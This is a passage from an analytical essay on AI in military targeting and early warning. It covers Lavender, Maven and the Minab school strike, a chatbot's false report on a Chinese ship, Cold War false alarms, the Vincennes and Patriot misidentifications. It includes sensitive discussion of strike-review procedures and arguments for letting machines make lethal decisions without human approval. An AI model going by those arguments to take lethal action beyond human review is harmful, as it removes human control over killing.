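The Israeli military rejects this account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and denies that it selects targets. The IDF's procedures require an analyst to identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. The database cannot be the only basis for identifying someone as a target. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF added that analysts must examine each target independently and that the database is not a list of people eligible for attack.

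Some of the IDF's account could be true alongside the testimony, because a tired officer may skip an independent examination that the procedure requires. But the sources say the army dropped that requirement for junior suspects, which the IDF denies. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. The accounts of six people with direct experience are reasonable grounds for believing that some officers worked this way early in the war, but much weaker grounds for estimating how many did or how many people died because of it.

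The testimony also seems to conflict with the Israeli experiments, in which soldiers were warier of a machine's information than of an officer's. Orders may explain the difference. Participants in the experiments were free to refuse a strike, while +972 Magazine's sources say the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. Under such an instruction, a person's private doubts about a machine may have little effect on the decision.

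### The first day of the Iran war

The United States used AI in targeting on a larger scale at the start of its 2026 war with Iran. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the military struck 1,000 targets on the first day, in a coordinated barrage that Palantir's Maven Smart System made possible. Maven is a command-and-control system that combines intelligence and helps staff select targets.

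The pace of strikes alone doesn't show whether people reviewed the targets properly. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but planners can review fixed targets in the weeks before an opening barrage. Even within a single day, at five minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 83 hours of work, which four officers working around the clock could just about manage. If a proper review takes four hours, the same list needs 500 eight-hour shifts. Judging the reviews requires knowing how many people did them, when, and what they checked.

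The timing matters because an early review can be out of date by the time of a strike. Old data probably led to the strike that day on a school in Minab, and an officer who spent an hour studying the same file might have approved it too. According to Keating, Palantir responded by upgrading the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. That could remove some errors before they reach an officer, but it doesn't give the officer more time. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

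### Leaving fast decisions to machines

If the people nominally in control can't keep up, one answer is to remove them from the decision. In their next essay, Hill and Gerras argue that the United States should lead in developing AI that can make lethal decisions independently. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They also expect Russia and China to build such systems whether or not the United States does, because both countries have shrinking working-age populations, fear their own armies, and don't want to fall behind the United States.

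The argument for letting a machine fire without human approval of each target is strongest when an attack leaves no time for review. If a missile will hit a ship in two minutes, an approval process that takes five is useless. People can still decide beforehand what the defensive system may shoot at, where, and when to switch it on. Openly delegating the decision may also be more predictable than having people approve targets without checking them. Engineers can test a machine's rule thousands of times, and commanders can plan for the lack of individual checks only if they know about it.

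Even if humans are slow, the machine may still decide badly. Hill and Gerras accept this in part, and want machines to beat the best human experts in rigorous tests before taking over. A machine that passed could still fail against an enemy who behaves differently from the one in the test. ARI's paper warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can give confident, wrong answers in another, and that operators can't be relied on to notice in time.

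Arguments for speed also tend to draw on the "OODA loop", the US Air Force officer John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the popular reading, the side that completes the cycle faster wins. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this misreads Boyd, who put most weight on orientation, the work of making sense of a situation using experience, culture and new information. A commander who has mistaken an exercise for an attack gains nothing by responding sooner. Johnson also warns that restricting AI to low-level tactical decisions will not limit its effects to that level, since a small clash can have strategic consequences. In a crisis, faster decisions also leave a government less time to try alternatives to a strike.

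### Limiting the pace to what people can review

The opposite answer is to slow the machine down, or at least stop it from acting on more cases than people can examine. In the queue example, a limit of 10 cases an hour for each officer would keep the average delay at half an hour. Adding officers to a shared queue helps even if each officer's workload stays the same. With five officers and 50 cases an hour, the average delay would fall to about nine minutes, because a case no longer waits behind one slow review while another officer sits idle. Hill and Gerras are right that help is hard to find once everyone is overloaded, but armed forces can assign it in advance. They cannot keep adding reviewers indefinitely, because doubling a machine's output costs far less than doubling the number of trained reviewers.

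The case for a limit depends largely on whether the opponent is forcing the pace. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, accepts in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that machines may have to act faster than people against missiles and drone swarms, but he would keep deliberate and strategic strikes slow because they carry the greatest risks of escalation. A rough test is what would happen if the decision waited an hour. By then an incoming missile would have landed and a mobile launcher might have driven away, but a building would still be there.

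By this test, the army chose much of the reported pace in Gaza. Some of the targets might have moved, but the army decided how many people counted as targets, and superiors demanded more when the list ran short. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, so a force that finds 50 targets a day does not have to strike them all. He leaves open whether armies that hate each other would have restrained themselves without AI or attacked as many targets as their staffs could find. A country that expects its opponent's machines to strike within minutes also has a reason to speed up decisions that it would otherwise have taken slowly.

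Limiting how many recommendations an officer reviews also has weaknesses. When a machine ranks a long list and the officer sees only the top ten, the machine has already made most of the choice. Talbert calls this the triage trap, and distinguishes it from automation bias because the officer never can weigh the missing options. He wants doctrine to require that systems show alternative targets and competing explanations. An enemy can also exploit the limit by filling the queue with decoys. If six in ten recommendations are false, officers reviewing 10 an hour will see only four real ones in that time. Removing the limit might be worse, though, because a machine that can't recognise the decoys would waste missiles on them faster than an officer could.

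Talbert also proposes changes to the review. Someone other than the person who found the target should authorise the strike and give a one-sentence reason for it. The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it. Talbert concedes that these measures take time and people, that some would be impractical when a unit has only seconds, and that officers under pressure will find ways around them. Officers could, for example, copy the same reason from one strike to the next.

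Commanders could catch some of this by comparing review times with the length of the queue. If officers spend five minutes on a case when three are waiting and 40 seconds when thirty are waiting, the limit is too high or the unit needs more people. Even if review times stay the same, the commander still has to slip known errors into the queue to test whether officers are reviewing the cases carefully.

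## How a machine's error passes through a military organisation

An officer who approves a machine's mistaken recommendation may be the last person who could have stopped it. When an analyst puts a machine's mistake into an intelligence report, many other people usually have a chance to catch it as they read the report, summarise it, brief their superiors on it and give orders because of it. But each of them tends to see less of the original evidence than the person before.

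### The report on the Chinese ship

The clearest public example comes from CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

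The error began when a Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. According to CNN's reporting, as relayed in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

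Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's mistake. They halted the operation, and the ship sailed on.

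All of this comes from people CNN did not name. Four of them described the move to intercept the ship, and two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters where the intelligence about the ship's manifest originated, answered CNN's request for comment. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons later asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter cites the press reports and adds no new evidence, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

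Retellings of the story differ on who gathered the information. In most of them, the chatbot found and combined the public and secret information itself, but in the Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it both kinds. An analyst who had chosen the material could have checked the answer against it fairly easily, while one who had only asked a question might never have seen the intercepts behind the answer. The public account also does not show what kind of mistake the chatbot made. It may have invented the components or misread an ordinary item on a real list.

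The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement. Both governments would still have had several decisions to make after a boarding, and they have survived a similar dispute. In 1993 American officials wrongly accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks before an inspection in a Saudi port found no such ingredients, and although China was furious, neither side fired. The 2026 operation would have been more dangerous because it involved an armed boarding during a war.

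A Chinese officer who saw American aircraft heading for the ship could not have guessed that they had been sent because of a chatbot's mistake. The officer would have seen a deliberate American act and looked for its purpose. American commanders would have ordered the boarding deliberately while badly misjudging its purpose, so any fighting that followed would have been inadvertent escalation.

### How the error gained authority

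Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and how people or machines processed it. The analyst knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, but commanders apparently did not, since officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined the report closely. The report lost this fact, which its readers most needed, somewhere between the analyst and the commanders. Computers could strip information of its provenance long before chatbots existed. In 1979, an exercise tape put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning screens of NORAD, the North American air-defence command.

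Schuler infers that the familiar format made the false finding look like conventional intelligence. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, relaying CNN's account in Romanian, describes the standard report as the kind of document that military officials trust. The inference is reasonable, though no commander has said publicly that the format was why they believed this report. When a trained person had to write such a report, the document was some evidence that its author had spent hours with the sources. A chatbot can produce the same headings and careful tone in seconds, so the format is no longer much evidence of the work behind it.

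The number of people who have handled a report can be misleading in the same way. Suppose three reviewers see every report, and each would catch 70% of false ones if working alone. If their chances of catching a given error are independent, only 27 false reports in 1,000 get past all three. But if each reviewer reads less carefully because two others are also reading, and catches only 20%, then 512 in 1,000 get through, and the commander sees three approvals on each, as in the first case. CNN's sources did not reveal how many people approved the ship report, so outsiders cannot tell how much less careful reading contributed.

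Some sources blamed time pressure. Older intelligence officials said AI had pushed analysts to produce and share reports faster, and several sources thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily. The claim about age is an impression, and the West Point experiment can't test it because that experiment compared young cadets with young civilians. One source also said similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

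Different parts of the American government use different AI tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A commander who receives reports from four headquarters may therefore be reading reports that share a format but were checked in four different ways. The commander can probably predict how staff will respond to a report that looks authoritative, but it is much harder to predict which reports deserve that response.

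### Counting one report three times

An error can also become more convincing as people pass it on, if they mistake copies of a report for separate confirmations. Suppose that one ship in 100 on some route carries weapons components, and that an intelligence source flags half of those ships but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 ships, the source flags 50 of the 100 that carry components and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. A flagged ship therefore has a 50 in 545 chance, or about 9%, of carrying components, however many copies of the report a commander reads.

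The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag is ten times as likely for a ship with components as for a harmless one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds by ten. With n independent reports,

odds after = odds before × 10ⁿ,

and the odds before any report are 1 to 99.

| Reports taken as independent | Odds that the ship carries components | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
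| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

Suppose the commander reads the same report three times, in the original, a regional summary and a morning briefing. The chance that the flag is correct is still 9%, because the summary and the briefing repeat the same flag for the same 545 ships, including the harmless ones. A commander who treats them as three independent sources will be 91% sure. If the reports concerned a coming attack, a government prepared to strike first at anything above 60% would strike because of this mistake, when the correct figure would have led it to wait.

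A commander can avoid most of this error by allowing for the possibility that the reports are copies, without knowing that they are. Even a one-in-ten chance that all three come from the same source lowers the probability that the ship is a threat from 91% to about 24%. Three independent sources would all wrongly flag the same harmless ship only once in 8,000 times, but a single source and its copies would do so once in 20. So when all three reports flag a harmless ship, copying is a much more likely explanation than three independent mistakes.

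Language models make copied information harder to recognise. When a staff officer copied a paragraph from another report, a careful reader used to be able to spot the repeated sentences. A chatbot can summarise one report in different words for five headquarters, and another chatbot can then combine the summaries as if they were separate evidence. CNN's account does not indicate that this happened with the Chinese ship. But combining public and secret information can hide a milder version of the problem, for example if someone in an intercepted call is just repeating a news website's claim.

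### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Correct information about the site had not been passed on. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

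At least one American analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, according to press reports cited in a 13 July letter from 25 U.S. senators (2026). The analyst entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative database planners use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

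The letter also mentions a more damaging allegation, that staff ignored the system's warnings about dated intelligence for "expediency". If that is true, the problem went beyond two unconnected databases, because people preparing the strikes had a reason to recheck the intelligence and chose not to. The accounts of the imagery also seem inconsistent. NDTV cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school, but pictures of that age would date from about 2019, after the playground had appeared.

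No public evidence shows that AI caused the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed human error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The database had listed the site incorrectly for years before the war, and planners working from it by hand could have chosen the same target.

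Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation nevertheless list overreliance on AI among the failures that led to the strike, along with outdated intelligence, hurried planning and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. Nobody from those teams had reviewed the site. The officials' complaint about AI is that some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

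Both accounts could be true. Maven may have worked as Palantir intended while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. In that case, staff misunderstood what the machine did. Maven's pace could have made this worse by leaving less time to check a recent photograph. But to show that AI made the difference, investigators would need evidence that a slower staff would have caught the error, and the staff who reviewed the site between 2019 and the war had plenty of time and did not correct it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also said targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

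The investigation's report might settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. The investigation began in March, and according to the senators' letter, investigators reportedly submitted the report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers had told some personnel of plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. So far, the public knows of its findings only through unnamed officials.

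### Whether such failures are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. In such systems, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add complexity. Hill and Gerras apply Perrow's theory to overloaded officers.

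AI does tighten the coupling, because an analyst can go from a question to a finished report in minutes, and commanders can begin to act on it before anyone has read the sources. But neither case fits the rest of the theory very well. Perrow distinguished between accidents caused by unexpected interactions and accidents in which a part fails and the damage follows a foreseeable route. The false finding about the ship went from an analyst to a report to a commander, which is the route every intelligence report takes. That is grounds for some optimism, since people can put a check on a route they know about.

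Scott Snook, then a US Army officer, offered an explanation that fits Minab better. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about the accident in 1994 in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook found that the units involved had slowly adapted the written rules to their own work, a process he called "practical drift". Helicopter crews, for example, had got used to entering the area before fighters had swept it, while the fighter pilots believed no friendly aircraft would be there ahead of them. These habits did little harm while the units rarely depended on one another. On the day of the accident they did depend on one another, and each assumed the others were still following the rules.

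If the reports about Minab are right, something similar happened there. An analyst recorded a correction in one tool, planners trusted that the database was current, and some staff relied on Maven to detect it if it wasn't. These habits did no harm while the entry sat in a database, but the order for an overwhelming assault made all of them matter within days.

Other researchers have asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control in the 1980s, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations train their people constantly, have them check one another's work, let junior members halt an operation, and reward those who admit mistakes. In a story often repeated in this literature, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight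 deck. The crew diverted the ship's aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

The ship incident gives this view some support, since officials rechecked the intelligence and stopped an operation that was already under way. But a carrier's crew learns quickly because everyone can see a bad landing. An analyst may never find out whether a ship was carrying what a report claimed, and may repeat the same mistake for years. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces. He expected the optimists to do better but found more support for Perrow, partly because organisations with reputations to protect are bad at learning from near misses. The delay over Minab is an example of this problem. The Pentagon may have shared the lessons privately,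 but a command that hasn't seen the findings can't learn from them.

### Labels, source checks and the changes to Maven

Provenance labels would have addressed the ship incident most directly. A label saying only "AI-assisted" would be of little use, because in a force where millions of people have chatbots it would soon appear on nearly every document. A better label would give the original source of each important claim, when a person last checked it, and which steps a machine carried out. Many readers are not allowed to see the details of an intercept, but with its reference number they could see that three reports rest on the same one. The commander in the ship example could then count sources instead of reports and arrive at 9%.

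The idea is not entirely new. Since 2007 an American intelligence community directive has required analysts to cite sources in finished analysis. It is unknown whether the ship report had citations that nobody followed or had none. Labels are also easy to lose when someone pastes a paragraph into an email or asks a chatbot to summarise it. They might even make some decisions worse. If commanders are as wary of machines as the Israeli personnel in Shereshevsky's experiments, a prominent AI label could lead some of them to dismiss a sound warning.

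A mandatory source check goes further, because it requires someone to read the original evidence before forces act. In the ship's case, that person would have compared the claim about nuclear components with the manifest and the intercepts before the aircraft took off. Asking the same chatbot whether it was right would not count as a check. Warner, Reed and Coons want standards that ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No procedure can guarantee that, and trying to do so could greatly delay every report. If a headquarters receives 100 reports a day and each check takes two hours, checking them all requires 25 people working eight-hour shifts. If only three of the reports would lead commanders to send forces somewhere, one person can check those three in six hours. A report that could lead to an operation against another nuclear power's ship should clearly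 be checked.

Neither remedy would necessarily have saved the school. A label could have correctly traced the target to the official database, and a planner who checked that database would have found the site listed as military. The planner needed to know when someone had last examined the site. Suppose that 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year. A seven-year-old entry then has about a 7% chance of being wrong, and a list of 1,000 such entries would contain almost 70 wrong ones. A rule that blocks strikes on any fixed site without a recent review would force someone to look. Connecting the analysts' tool to the database would also help, provided that a note such as the one from 2019 put the entry on hold until somebody resolved it. But if staff did ignore warnings to save time, they must not be able to click through the block, and only a senior officer should be able to lift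 it.

The upgrade Keating describes is meant to address this problem by having Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target. It has already found some anomalies, according to one unnamed person in Bloomberg's reporting, as cited by Zee News. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many bad entries the system misses or how many good ones it wrongly flags. The system also cannot find a correction in a database it cannot access.

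The upgrade could let more outdated entries through if it leads staff to check less. Suppose human reviewers catch half of all outdated entries. If Maven catches 80% and the reviewers keep checking as before, only 10% get through. If the reviewers stop checking, 20% get through, which is still better than the original 50%. But if Maven catches only 40% and the reviewers rely on it entirely, 60% get through. Central Command could test which case is closest to reality by planting outdated entries in its exercises. It also needs to put in writing who is responsible for outdated entries, because before Minab some of its staff thought Maven would catch them, and Palantir says that was never its responsibility.

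## False alarms and misidentification in computerised warning and air defence

An officer watching for missiles or hostile aircraft may have only a few minutes to act, whereas a planner with a building on a target list can usually wait for a recent photograph of it. If the officer waits for better evidence, it may be too late to respond. The job requires computers because nobody could combine the sensor data by hand in time. But the officer then sees that data only through the computer, so a software fault or a misread screen can make it appear that an attack is under way.

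### How a warning becomes a decision

The American missile-warning system of around 1980 is unusually well documented because its failures led to several investigations. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD in Colorado processed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive. One launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner and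 might destroy the command posts.

Officers judged an alarm in stages. Duty officers at the four posts first compared their data. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A final conference would bring in the president. Satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also detect other sources of heat, so the duty officers conferred often. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly two a week. Hart and Goldwater counted four alarms that led to a threat assessment conference and none that led to a conference with the president.

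### How a crisis changes what an alarm means

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how accurate the system is and how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack, and the peacetime chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Ten million such days would include 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. About 9% of alarms (99 of 1,099) would be real.

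If the daily chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100 during a crisis, ten thousand such days would bring 100 attacks. The system would again detect 99 of them, but would give only about one false alarm. An alarm would now be real about 99% of the time, although the system itself has not changed. In peace and crisis alike, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.0001, or 9,900, just as each independent flag multiplied the odds for the ship by ten.

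In the earlier example, a government would strike once it thought an attack more than 60% likely. An alarm from this system would push that government past 60% if, before the alarm, it had put the chance of an attack that day above about 1 in 6,600.

The same calculation applies when leaders overestimate the risk of attack. If they think the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, they will be 99% sure that an alarm is real when the chance is only 50%. A crisis can also make false alarms more common, because the other side moves its forces and frightened officers accept weaker evidence. If false alarms became 100 times as common, an alarm would be real only half the time even if the daily chance of attack had really risen to 1 in 100.

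This makes officers' decisions hard to predict from their record. A crew that has calmly dismissed alarms for years in peacetime could, reasoning in the same way, believe the next alarm if it came in a crisis.

### Simulated missiles and stray 2s

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon simultaneously showed a large Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) reports that NORAD sent up ten fighters and that the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers had reason to doubt the warning because tension with the Soviet Union was low and the radar sites reported no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The satellites had not confirmed an attack either, and officials rejected the alarm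 after six minutes, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

Staff had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The records therefore do not establish the usual explanation, that someone loaded an exercise tape by mistake. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money. The separate test centre it got afterwards cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

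The next serious failure, which had a simpler cause, began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers caught on the ground would not survive. The screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from land. Soon the Pentagon's screen also showed missiles launched from submarines.

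Within minutes, all the command posts had decided that the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

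The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending the other posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared. A program change meant to catch a repeat did not recognise it at once, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

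The most famous story from these alarms is hard to date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he got a third call saying that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, and Kimball (2019) in June 1980. The hour fits June, as does the figure of 2,200, which looks like an error from a chip that inserted 2s. But Robert Gates, whose memoir is the source of the story, blamed exercise tapes, which fits November.

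Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, because people had correctly judged the data to be false and prevented any irrevocable step. They were less sure that the same people would have recognised a real attack if it had come while they were looking for the source of the false data.

Scott Sagan doubts that the human safeguards were as strong as officials claimed. He argues that the outcome could have been worse if the false warnings had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the possible path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected real missiles, so if the chip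 had failed that night, the satellite data would have seemed to confirm the false 2s it produced.

### Petrov's decision

The best-known false alarm occurred on 26 September 1983, when computers at a Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow indicated one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was false. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

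No official Soviet inquiry is public, so the details come mainly from interviews that Petrov and others gave after the Cold War. He gave several reasons for his decision. The warning system was new and he did not trust it. Operators watching for missiles by other means had detected none, though he told the BBC in 2013 that the protocol required him to rely on the computer. He also thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles.

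This last reason greatly weakened the alarm as evidence of an attack. Suppose that only one American attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, but that false alarms would usually show so few. The alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10, instead of 9,900. Even with a prior chance of 1 in 100, the chance that the attack is real falls from 99% to 9%. But the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

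How Soviet commanders and political leaders would have treated a report of five missiles is unknown. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes further than the evidence when it repeats the popular version, in which only a doubting officer "stopped the Soviets from launching retaliatory nuclear missiles". Petrov could not launch anything. More senior officers and the political leaders would have had to decide, and their radars would have shown no missiles arriving. But they would have had little time and were already afraid. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A year later, in a letter published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB still described its most important task as not missing a real threat of nuclear attack.

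Petrov believed that his training as an engineer made him less likely to pass the alarm on than colleagues with a purely military education. If he was right, his decision is weak evidence that human judgement is a reliable safeguard, because the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. Even if only one in five officers on the rota would have rejected the alarm, there would have been a one-in-five chance that one of them was on duty, so a single success does not show that most officers would have done the same. His superiors could not have predicted his decision either. Anyone who had read the protocol would have expected him to report an attack, and Petrov himself later called his decision a 50-50 guess.

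The American officers' response in June 1980 is better evidence for human judgement than Petrov's decision. Staff at several command posts compared data from different sources and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. They had experience, having handled about two possible threats a week. A commander can train people to make such comparisons and predict with some confidence that they will. But the circumstances in June 1980 made the warning easy to doubt, while Petrov had to decide alone in 1983, when tensions were much higher.

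### Correct data, misread on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar and other data to track targets, had recorded the flight accurately. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the airliner was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. But the crew told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

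According to the investigation, people made the identification. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and nobody had advertised it as able to. This differs from the account by Kahn and colleagues, who describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification by the computer. At first, some of the crew's evidence did point to a fighter. Aircraft carry transponders that answer an electronic query with a code, and early in the flight an operator received one reply with a code that Iranian F-14s used. He had aimed the query at the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away. He may have picked up a real signal from a military aircraft on the ground and attributed it to the airliner.

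The error about altitude, by contrast, had no basis in the data. In the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the operator who maintained the air picture called out that the aircraft was descending, while his own console showed it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence could have checked this on his own console, but he passed the report on without looking. He later testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Three other crew members supported the report, but it's unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently, so the captain may have heard one mistake several times. The captain could not see the altitude on the large screen he was using, and he was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

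A medical team suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The crew had reason to expect an attack because intelligence reports had warned of one around the Fourth of July, Iran had just moved F-14s to that airport, and the gunboats were already fighting. An officer should be readier to believe evidence of an attack during a crisis, but on the Vincennes the expectation seems to have changed what the operator thought the evidence was. Accurate data can't correct that kind of error unless someone else looks at the data.

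Another American ship, the USS Sides, tracked the airliner and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. That judgement did not reach the Vincennes's captain in time to stop him.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the crew and blamed Iran's actions. Its senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe still wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending,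 which would have shown the captain the correct data.

### Wrong labels, believed by Patriot crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had misclassified both aircraft as missiles, one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

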